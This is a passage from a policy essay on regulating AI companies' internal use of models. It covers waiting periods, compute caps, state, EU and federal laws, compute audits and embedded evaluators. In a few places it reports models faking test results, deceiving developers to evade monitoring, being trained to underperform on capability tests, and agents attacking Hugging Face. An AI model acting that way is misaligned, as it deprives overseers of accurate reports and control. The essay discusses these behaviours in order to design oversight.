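Halving the speed of research delays model 5 by 169 days, and more than half of that delay comes before model 2. The wait delays model 2 by only 30 days, but it gradually becomes the tighter limit. The step from model 4 to model 5 takes 11 days with no limit, 23 days at half speed and 30 days under the wait. By then research is so fast that the company finishes a new model before its staff are allowed to use the previous one.

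The AI Futures Project found the same pattern when it compared its nine-month lag with minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. Progress was faster under the lag than under the minimum shares at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels. Since the group values time late in the takeoff more than time early on, a hundred days gained by the lag could be worth more than a hundred gained by the minimum shares.

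But a rule that has little effect at first must still be in force when its effect becomes large. A waiting period that barely slowed a company in 2027 would slow it greatly just as its models became able to improve themselves, and the company would then have a strong reason to ask for an exemption. This supports elifland and romeo's view that a combination of limits would be best.

### One model behind most of the figures

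These estimates are not independent. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which also published Larsen and Dean's estimate, and Gould and Bostock ran the group's takeoff model. The two sets of figures for waiting periods agree largely because they come from the same model. If that model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, all of these estimates are wrong.

Lifland's figures are also medians of wide distributions, and they assume that every incremental improvement has to wait. Amodei's proposed law would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so staff could use small improvements immediately and the delay would be shorter. annawang's proposed rule has a similar exemption, but a series of small improvements would eventually trigger a new wait.

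The figures for the 14-day wait hold only if a company keeps to it throughout the takeoff. Anthropic's trial does not bind its competitors. If one of them is a few weeks behind, Anthropic's wait may change which company reaches a milestone first more than it changes when the milestone is first reached.

Forecasts that assume no limits have changed a lot. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, gave a 50 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2029. After METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

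In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of full automation in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting. When progress is exponential, small changes in the rate of acceleration can move a forecast date a long way. Mowshowitz also warns against plans that fail if the crucial events take longer than expected.

#### What happens if research judgement improves slowly

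A more specific criticism concerns research taste, the judgement to choose good experiments and interpret them. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, modified the AI Futures Project's model by dividing research into three steps. Researchers try ideas in small experiments, run the best one at full scale, and hope that a gain on their test reflects real value.

The last two steps require different kinds of taste. Researchers find out fairly quickly whether a small result holds up at full scale, so AI can learn to predict that. It is much harder to measure whether a better score reflects a better model, because the model may have learned to game the test, and the answer may come only from real-world use.

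In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first kind of taste but lowers it to half a standard deviation for the second. This change moves the projected date for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029, without any pacing policy.

This one assumption therefore moves the date by 20 months, more than any limit in the forecast table does. The lower rate is also a guess, because nobody has measured how fast the harder kind of taste improves. But that rate fits the experiments in which agents did the engineering well and misjudged what their results meant.

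Slower improvement also changes how the limits compare. If each model in the invented company makes research only 1.3 times as fast as the previous model did, the company finishes model 5 on day 390 with no limit. The 60-day wait then adds only 55 days, compared with 101 in the faster case, while halving the speed of research adds 390 days, compared with 169. Waiting periods therefore delay a fast takeoff more than a slow one. A compute cap delays both, and delays a slow takeoff much more, although growth in the company's total compute would reduce that delay.

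### Other ways to estimate the effect of a cap

A simple calculation gives some support to the estimate that a 15 percent cap would gain a year. According to ronbodkin, the AI Futures Project's median date for automating nearly all white-collar work is July 2027. A cap starting in January 2027 would have to stretch the remaining six months to 18, which means slowing research to a third of its normal pace. Greenblatt's formula gives 52 percent of the normal pace if labour stays the same and 23 percent if AI does all the labour, so a year is plausible if AI already does much of the work and compute does not grow too quickly.

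*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which comes from outside the AI Futures Project, makes nearly the opposite assumption. Its model treats compute as the bottleneck in AI research and leaves out both human and AI labour. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially at a steady rate.

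In their model, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, *A*. Experiments improve those methods, and the speed of improvement depends on experimental compute, *E*. If *C* and *E* stay in proportion, the result after a short adjustment is

growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of (*E* + *C*),

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast.

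Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used the same methods but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the model requires. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families, and about 95 percent after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. They do not consider this decisive, because the test covers only two families and the line seems to flatten slightly at the top.

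Under OpenAI's projection of its spending, compute growth slows from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays agents that can complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Agents that can complete such tasks 80 percent of the time arrive seven years later than the old trend implies. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth has slowed.

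These delays come from slower growth in compute, whereas Larsen and Dean's cap would cut compute once, by a factor of 4.3, for the company in their example. Under the model's logic, this should delay progress by about as long as research compute takes to grow back to its old level. If compute grows by 180 percent a year, the rate in ronbodkin's model, that takes about 17 months. A rule that halved the growth rate would double the time to every later milestone, so it would eventually cause far more delay than any one-off cut.

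In this model, a waiting period would not delay progress, because AI labour has no effect on it. This conclusion is surely too strong, because the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep accelerating their own improvement without more compute, and waiting periods exist largely to slow that process. The model is also hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic, unless research compute grew faster, as Tadepalli suspects. Its projected dates, from November 2025, now look too late.

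Even so, it strengthens the case for caps. A cap gains time whether compute or AI labour is the main constraint, while a waiting period does so only if AI labour matters a great deal.

### Safety research paid for by customers

Delay is only a means of reducing risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether a company could reduce risk by doing more safety research without slowing its capabilities research. The company would free up the extra compute by giving customers less service.

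Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one company during its takeoff. At full speed, the company spends 50 percent of its compute on capabilities research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on customers. Its total compute doubles every six months, and the company takes 18 months to go from fully automated programming to AI that outperforms top experts.

The chance of catastrophe grows with every month a model of a given capability is in use, and with every gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Slowing down increases the risk from use because each level lasts longer, and leaves the risk from capability gains unchanged. But it also gives safety researchers more time before each new level, and what they learn reduces both risks from then on.

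A regulator in the model may not take more than 11.5 percent of the services that customers would have received during the takeoff, which is equivalent to about two months of average service. It also may not delay any capability by more than a year. Within those limits, Gan compares two ways to pay for safety research:

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | With extra safety compute taken from customers |
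|---|---|
| 75 percent | 51 percent |
| 25 percent | 14 percent |

In both cases, the result is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that could also cut capabilities research. The customer-funded version does not delay any capability. It works best if the company does more of the safety research early, because knowledge gained early reduces the risk for the rest of the takeoff.

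Cutting capabilities research delays progress in this model, but by less than Larsen and Dean estimate. Research speed rises with the square root of research compute. By Gan's equations, reducing research's share of compute from 50 to 15 percent would extend the 18-month takeoff by about seven months, to about 25 months. Without growth in total compute, the delay would be about 15 months, so the company's new chips would cancel about half the effect of the cap.

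Gan's percentages follow from assumed risks and are not estimates of real ones. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the AI Futures Project's own example, so the study is only partly independent of the group's work. The result also depends on extra compute producing useful safety knowledge. If alignment needs years of human thought, or if much of the safety research also makes models more capable, taking compute from customers will achieve less.

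The answer also depends on how much of its compute a company already uses for capabilities research. Above 64 percent, customers lose less if some of the safety compute comes from that research, because a small cut to a very large research budget causes little delay. This holds even if customers could use all the compute that the research frees up once the takeoff is over. The company in Larsen and Dean's example uses exactly 64 percent. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers, and concludes that such a company should take compute from capabilities research as well.

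## What existing and proposed laws say about models used only inside a company

Forecasts of delay assume that companies obey the limit, but so far compliance is voluntary. Under most AI law, as under product law, duties begin when something reaches the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines four American and European frameworks and finds that each has gaps that can leave internal models without oversight. Whether a law could support an increment limit on internal work depends on which event triggers its duties, whether they cover internal use, and whether officials can stop the work or only learn about it.

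### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute from any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

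A large developer's most visible duty is to publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer does not have to publish this report for a model used only inside the company.

The law also places duties on developers for internal use. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable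 schedule of its choosing, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The public can't see these summaries. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, one amendment made them confidential and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements. Another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

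Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, whether or not the model is on sale. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The "cover stories" that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described to Mills might qualify if the companies judged the increase in risk to be material.

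SB 53 therefore lets California learn something about internal use, but not stop it. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a company that fails to file a required document, makes misleading statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes.

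SB 53 comes closest to limiting an internal step by requiring a company to follow its own framework. If Anthropic wrote its 14-day wait into its framework and then ignored it, the attorney general could sue. But the company decides what the framework contains and has 30 days to publish and justify a change, so it could apparently drop the wait, start using the new model internally the next day, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

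SB 53's compute threshold is another weakness, because most Claude models of 2026 fell below it. If Anthropic's figures include all later training, the law's internal-use duties don't apply to those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments aligning it with California's SB 53 in March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same definition of deployment and nearly the same wording on internal use. The two laws differ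 mainly in how the state gets information and enforces the rules.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the regulator accepts |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
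| Protection for whistleblowers in the act | For staff who deal with critical safety risks | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's registration rule is a bit like a licence in that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The duty can therefore begin as early as training. But the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, not the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

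The act also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A Californian company could keep an unreleased model from being covered by training and running it outside New York and not letting staff in the state use it.

These rules could become stricter. The regulator, an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, may add its own reporting requirements. A bill summarised in LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) would have the office set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk. If those standards included a waiting period, a company could no longer remove it by editing its framework. The bill went to a Senate committee in May 2026.

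### Whether the EU AI Act reaches internal models

The EU AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment. Its duties depend on two events, "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The first means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. The second means supplying an AI system for its first use, to someone else or for the developer's "own use".

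A company's internal research tool fits the second definition quite well, but the Act applies this definition to systems, not models. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the tools, interface and permissions that let people use it. For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the article that sets the Act's scope mentions only placing on the market.

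Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings of that article that would cover internal use:

- A developer puts a system into service when it makes the system available for its own use in the EU.
- A developer places a system on the market when it makes the system available for business use in the EU, and its own business counts.
- A developer based in the EU, or the EU staff of a foreign one, are "deployers" of any internal system they use.
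- A foreign developer comes under the Act if people in the EU, such as its own staff there, use the output of a system that runs abroad.

Apollo Research then considers three objections. One is that the article never mentions putting a model into service, so using a general-purpose model internally might not trigger any obligations. This objection can be answered with Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that writes and runs code for a company's researchers needs tools and permissions, so it will nearly always be part of a system. The answer is persuasive, but a company could contest it because recitals only guide interpretation.

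The EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research, and a company might argue that this covers automated AI research. Apollo Research reads the exemption narrowly, because one of the Act's recitals distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. The EU's chemicals regulation similarly treats scientific research as controlled work on a laboratory scale. On this reading, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to behave badly so that they can study it, but not one that helps build the next version of a commercial model such as Claude. The European Commission could still choose a broader definition that includes very large projects, such as the particle collider at CERN.

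The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research reads this as covering only work done before any deployment, including internal deployment. Even on this reading, which would let the Act reach internal use, training a model would not by itself make the Act apply. The Act could therefore support a limit on internal use much more easily than one on training runs.

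All four readings require some connection with the EU. If an American company kept an internal system and everything the system produced away from its European staff, none would clearly apply. A regulator might argue that a later product sold in Europe was the internal system's "output" because the system had written some of the product's code, but that is a very broad interpretation of the word.

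A Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, sets more detailed requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, and reassess them after material changes, such as new tools or more computing power for running the model. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk. They must send the authorities a detailed report only when they place a model on the market, so Kwon and Casper expect officials to learn about purely internal systems mainly from companies' general safety frameworks and incident reports. But if internal use counts as placing a model on the market under Recital 97, companies should have to send the detailed report for internal models too.

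The Commission's powers were also designed for models on the market. Article 93 of the Act lets it request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model from the market doesn't stop the company's staff from using it, and it is unclear whether a request to reduce a systemic risk could stop them.

### Three gaps that the laws share

Kwon and Casper identify three recurring problems: unclear scope, one-time checks on systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information.

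SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use the word "extensively" without defining it, which leaves their scope unclear. Extensive use could depend on how long staff use a model, how much they use it, or how far the company relies on the results. A model may also move from experiments to everyday work so gradually that no one can say when its internal deployment began. A waiting period avoids this problem only if the law starts it at a definite event, such as the end of training.

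One-time checks work for products that stay the same between versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal system in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company won't have had to disclose any of the changes if its own criteria classed each one as minor. By the time the quarterly summary arrives, the system may have split into several versions for different jobs. A cap on the size of a step could fail in the same way unless it counted small improvements together.

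Regulators know little about internal systems because no customers can complain about them and no outside researchers or competitors can examine them. Some laws let officials demand documents, but officials must first know that a company has a system the law covers, and they may need the documents to find that out. New York's register will identify which companies to watch, but not which models they have. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

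One proposal is to base duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, but companies would still decide how to describe that work. The total compute spent running a system would be easier to check, but it tracks danger less closely, since a harmless coding assistant might use more compute than a risky experiment. A legislature could use both, with the compute trigger as a backstop for companies that describe everything as research.

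### Federal bills that stop at the company door

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal evaluation programme under the Department of Energy. Developers of the largest models would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This duty would arguably apply to internal models too, because it covers anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

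The bill's ban is much narrower, because it would only stop a developer that hadn't complied from deploying a model, which the bill defines as releasing it "outside the custody of the developer". Officials could demand to examine an internal model, but they could not use the ban to stop the company from working with it. Kwon and Casper add that a company could run such a model for years, in breach of its duty to take part, without officials learning that it existed.

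Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October 2026, also focused on release. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026).

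The numbers match those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but that definition requires only a foreseeable and material risk, not an imminent one. In the takeover argument from *Beware delaying public deployment*, a model that automates research may hurt nobody itself, and the catastrophe comes from a successor, perhaps several generations later. The first model would probably pass a test of imminent harm, even if the test applied to internal use.

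The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Depending on the final wording, a federal law could have removed the duties California imposes on internal use without replacing them.

### Amodei's principles for a federal law

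Six weeks later, Amodei's principles for legislation went much further than the draft. Risk assessments would be due at the start of training or internal deployment, so they would no longer depend on a launch. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents caused by a model (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks including biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.

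The November principles would also let the government block training and internal deployment that posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Under the October draft, the government could not have blocked a dangerous internal model until its developer tried to release it. "Unacceptable risk" is a looser standard than imminent harm to 50 people, so the government could act earlier, but companies would find it harder to predict what it would allow.

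Two of the five principles come closer to limiting the step between models than a power to block dangerous models, which sets no such limit. One is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, for which Amodei suggests a waiting period. The other would moderate "the rate at which AI capabilities advance across the industry". To enforce it, a legislature would need to choose a rate and a way to measure it.

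Amodei would make the federal law a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and would not let compliance protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz quotes this proposal and agrees on both points. Developers can be liable for harm caused by internal models. If one escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could sue even if the developer had never sold the model. But courts normally award damages only after harm has occurred, and Mowshowitz doubts that the threat of lawsuits alone gives companies strong enough incentives.

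Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

### The White House's voluntary route

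The Trump administration has so far preferred agreements with companies to regulation. The vice president praised this approach when the White House announced its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (the announcement is covered in Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Six companies accepted voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was less impressed and summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

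These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so its auditors could in principle examine models it never releases. Amodei writes that the accord also advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluation. In early December the White House gave the companies until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). None of the reported commitments caps a model's capabilities or delays its use. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

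The executive order of June 2026 set up a scheme for government access to models before release, which is also voluntary. The access period was cut from 90 days in a draft to 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Either period would affect when customers got the model, not when the company's researchers did. The review framework was ready by 1 August, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

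### Turning a report into a limit

None of these laws limits how much more capable a company's next internal model may be, or makes its researchers wait before using it. SB 53 requires reports and a framework that the company writes for itself. The RAISE Act will soon require much the same. The EU AI Act may require risk assessments for internal models, if the authorities accept Apollo Research's interpretation.

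The export controls of June 2026 had a more direct effect because they barred some of Anthropic's foreign employees from using two of its models. But they did not limit what the rest of the staff could build or how soon those employees could use it.

California could turn its reporting duty into a waiting period with a fairly short amendment. SB 53 already calls for a company to review its safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively. Legislators could require a fixed number of days between that review and the model's first use in AI research, and let the attorney general seek a court order as well as a fine. They would have to replace "extensively" with a definite event. They would also have to lower the compute threshold or base it on the company's spending, because many of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 might otherwise be exempt.

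## Whether limits on internal work can be defined and checked

If California added a waiting period to SB 53, the law would have to define what counts as a new model, and someone would have to check whether the company's researchers had waited. Neither is hard with a public release, which has a name and a date. Both are harder with internal work, because training constantly produces new versions and one experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. Outsiders also can't see any of this work unless the company gives them access.

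### What counts as a new model

A limit on the step between models depends on which earlier model the law uses for comparison. annawang's test uses the last model that completed its wait. If one checkpoint in a family is substantially more capable than that model, the whole family has to wait.

A simpler rule would compare each checkpoint with the one before it, but then many small steps could add up to a large one. Suppose a law treats a gain of 5 points on a capability index as substantial, which is roughly how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones for much of 2026. A company's last model to complete its wait scored 100. The company saves a checkpoint every two weeks, each 2 points better than the one before.

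| Checkpoint | Score | Gain over the previous checkpoint | Gain over the model that scored 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 104 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 106 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 120 | 2 | 20 |

Under the simpler rule, no checkpoint gains 5 points, so staff may use each one without waiting. After 20 weeks, they are using a model 20 points better than the one they started with. Under annawang's test, checkpoint 3 is 6 points above the reference model, so the whole family has to wait from then on.

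If each checkpoint gains *g* points and the threshold is *d*, the simpler rule applies only when *g* ≥ *d*. annawang's test applies after *n* checkpoints, once

*n* × *g* ≥ *d*,

which has to happen eventually if the model keeps improving. Staff may still use checkpoints 1 and 2 without waiting, so the test tolerates an advance of just under 5 points. But these small advances can't accumulate, because a model that skipped the wait never becomes the new reference.

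A law would also have to define "substantially" as a number and specify a test that can measure it. If scores are accurate only to within 2 points, a checkpoint that scores 104 may have a true score of 106. The AI Futures Project suggests a single index that gives extra weight to risky skills, such as automating AI research, and includes some private tests so that companies can't prepare for them. A company might train a model to underperform on such an index, but the group expects auditors to be able to detect this, for example by training the model further on AI research tasks to bring out the hidden ability.

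Even an accurate score applies only to the conditions of the test. The company can make a model a much better researcher by giving it better tools or more time to reason, and neither change alters the model's hash.

A lag based on age avoids the comparison, since an auditor needs to know only when each checkpoint finished training. But a company that repaired a fault in a ten-month-old model would then have to wait another nine months to use the repaired version for research. The capability-based lag that elifland and romeo allow would solve this, but auditors would again have to measure capability.

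If the wait were only 10 or 14 days, a legislature could skip the comparison between models and require the wait for every checkpoint above a minimum level of capability, because a needless wait would do the company little harm. With a 90-day wait, a company would gain much more from an exemption for minor changes, and so would have more reason to dispute what counts as minor.

### Where safety research ends and capabilities research begins

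Waiting periods and compute caps both restrict capabilities research, so both need a definition of it. Larsen and Dean's definition includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't use its remaining compute to make its models much more capable.

Safety research produces many of the hard cases. A model that fakes its test results is untrustworthy and bad at programming, so training the fault away makes it safer and more useful. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor, debug and align its training runs. Debugging a run makes the resulting model easier to trust, and probably better too.

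Tests are hard to classify because their purpose depends on who reads the results. Results from the same hacking test can go into a safety report or help researchers see which of two training methods works better.

Under the broad definition, fixing the cheating and debugging the run both count as capabilities research, and the hacking test counts if researchers use it to choose a training method. Auditors then have fewer borderline cases to judge, but some safety research suffers. An hour of mixed work uses as much of a compute cap as an hour spent purely on capabilities, so a company in a race has good reason to cut the mixed work first.

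The line between safety and capabilities research matters less if the company has to publish its safety research, as the AI Futures Project suggests. An auditor would only have to check whether the company had published an experiment, not decide whether it was really about safety, and outsiders could easily spot flagrant cases of capabilities work.

The group also considers a version without compulsory publication. Auditors would check that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using the findings in frontier models. The share of compute reserved for safety research would depend on that estimate. This version protects trade secrets, but auditors would again have to make the difficult judgement.

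A rule like IFP's targets only the riskiest automated research, so it presumably would not cover most safety work, but someone would still have to list what counts as risky.

A deployment lag needs a slightly different boundary, because auditors have to decide whether a particular model conducted or assisted AI research. Improving the program that assigns chips to experiments would probably count, while fixing the payroll software clearly would not. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make these decisions with some practice.

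### An account of every chip

Definitions are of little use if outsiders can't see the work. Larsen and Dean propose verified compute allocation disclosures, a system of accounts for computing power that an independent auditor checks.

The company first logs every job on its chips and measures it in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The log records who ran the job, when, and on what kind of chip. For a research job, it also includes the code and datasets. For a job that runs a finished model, it includes the model's name, the amount of text processed, and a transcript, unless the company has promised not to keep one.

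The log also links jobs to one another. If a coding agent running on the company's newest model launches an experiment, the entries for the agent and the experiment point to each other. An auditor checking a waiting period can therefore start from any experiment and find which model launched it.

The company then adds up the hours. Different chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so it converts everything into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. If it spends 10,000 hours on H100s to serve customers and 4,000 hours on a newer chip for capabilities research, and counts one newer chip as 2.5 H100s, research takes 50 percent of its compute. If it counts the newer chip as two H100s, the figure is 44 percent. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including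 spare machines and racks it hasn't started using.

Next it publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes some of the projects it classified as something other than capabilities research. Larsen and Dean suggest describing about 30, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute each project used.

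A sample of that size is more powerful than it sounds. If 10 percent of the supposedly harmless compute were in the wrong category, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects came from that 10 percent would be

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If only 2 percent were in the wrong category, the chance of disclosing at least one of them would be about 45 percent in a single disclosure and 97 percent over six disclosures, or 12 weeks. A reader would still have to recognise the problem from a short description.

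Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure by confirming that the compute it can see matches the published shares and that the company isn't using compute elsewhere. Larsen and Dean want the company to publish through a channel that carries penalties for false statements, starting with the framework SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect the threat of liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully themselves.

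Larsen and Dean judge the basic version too weak to verify a real slowdown, when companies would be under much more pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. If this means 6 percent of total compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capabilities research might be using 21 percent. Parrack's square-root relation implies that its research would then be about 18 percent faster than the cap was meant to allow. That is tolerable, since the company in Larsen and Dean's example started at 64 percent. Under a 5 percent cap, the same error would let a company use more than twice the permitted compute, so a tight cap needs much better auditing than a loose one.

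Lifland argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips needs this kind of accounting, including limits on internal use and a requirement for approval before training. To enforce a deployment lag, auditors have to know that no internal job is running a restricted model, and to enforce a ban on unapproved training, that no such run is under way in any data centre. Even a rule that requires monitoring works only if the monitors cover all the compute.

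Larsen and Dean make a slightly weaker claim, that nearly every approach "strongly benefits" from the disclosures. This seems closer to the truth for now, because an auditor who can only talk to staff and look at their tools can still learn something about whether a company is keeping to a voluntary 14-day wait. But if the wait were long and breaking it could decide which company got ahead, Lifland would be right that partial checks aren't enough.

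Changing the event that starts the wait solves only part of the problem. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would forbid using a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Anyone could see when the 90 days began, but not what the company's researchers did with the model during that time.

Interviewing and protecting whistleblowers may be a cheaper way to verify how a company divides its compute. The AI Futures Project thinks this might be enough if the penalties were harsh, although it would prefer auditors inside the company.

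Technology could eventually reduce the need for trust. For example, devices could monitor traffic between chips, or cryptographic proofs could show that a job was what the company claimed. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reports that these tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to stop training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. The AI Futures Project expects embedded auditors and government enforcement to be enough for rules within one country.

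### Outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei set out a three-step plan that began with embedded evaluators, ahead of any agreement on the pace of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for wanting them, which is that testing only the finished model misses some risks. Earlier that year, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose long before there was a final version to test, so testing that version could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

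In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to safety, including details of compute and training, is too sensitive to publish. Evaluators can instead examine it and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can require the removal of some sensitive details.

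The heavy redactions in METR's autumn study of research speed show how much such removals can matter. But METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the terms, METR could also disagree publicly with the company, as it did in its review of the August risk report.

OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September too. The programme the company announced two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It has four assessors:

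- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine their own safeguards or those of their successors.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and intends to test the company's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests.
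- Goodfire is working on interpretability, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

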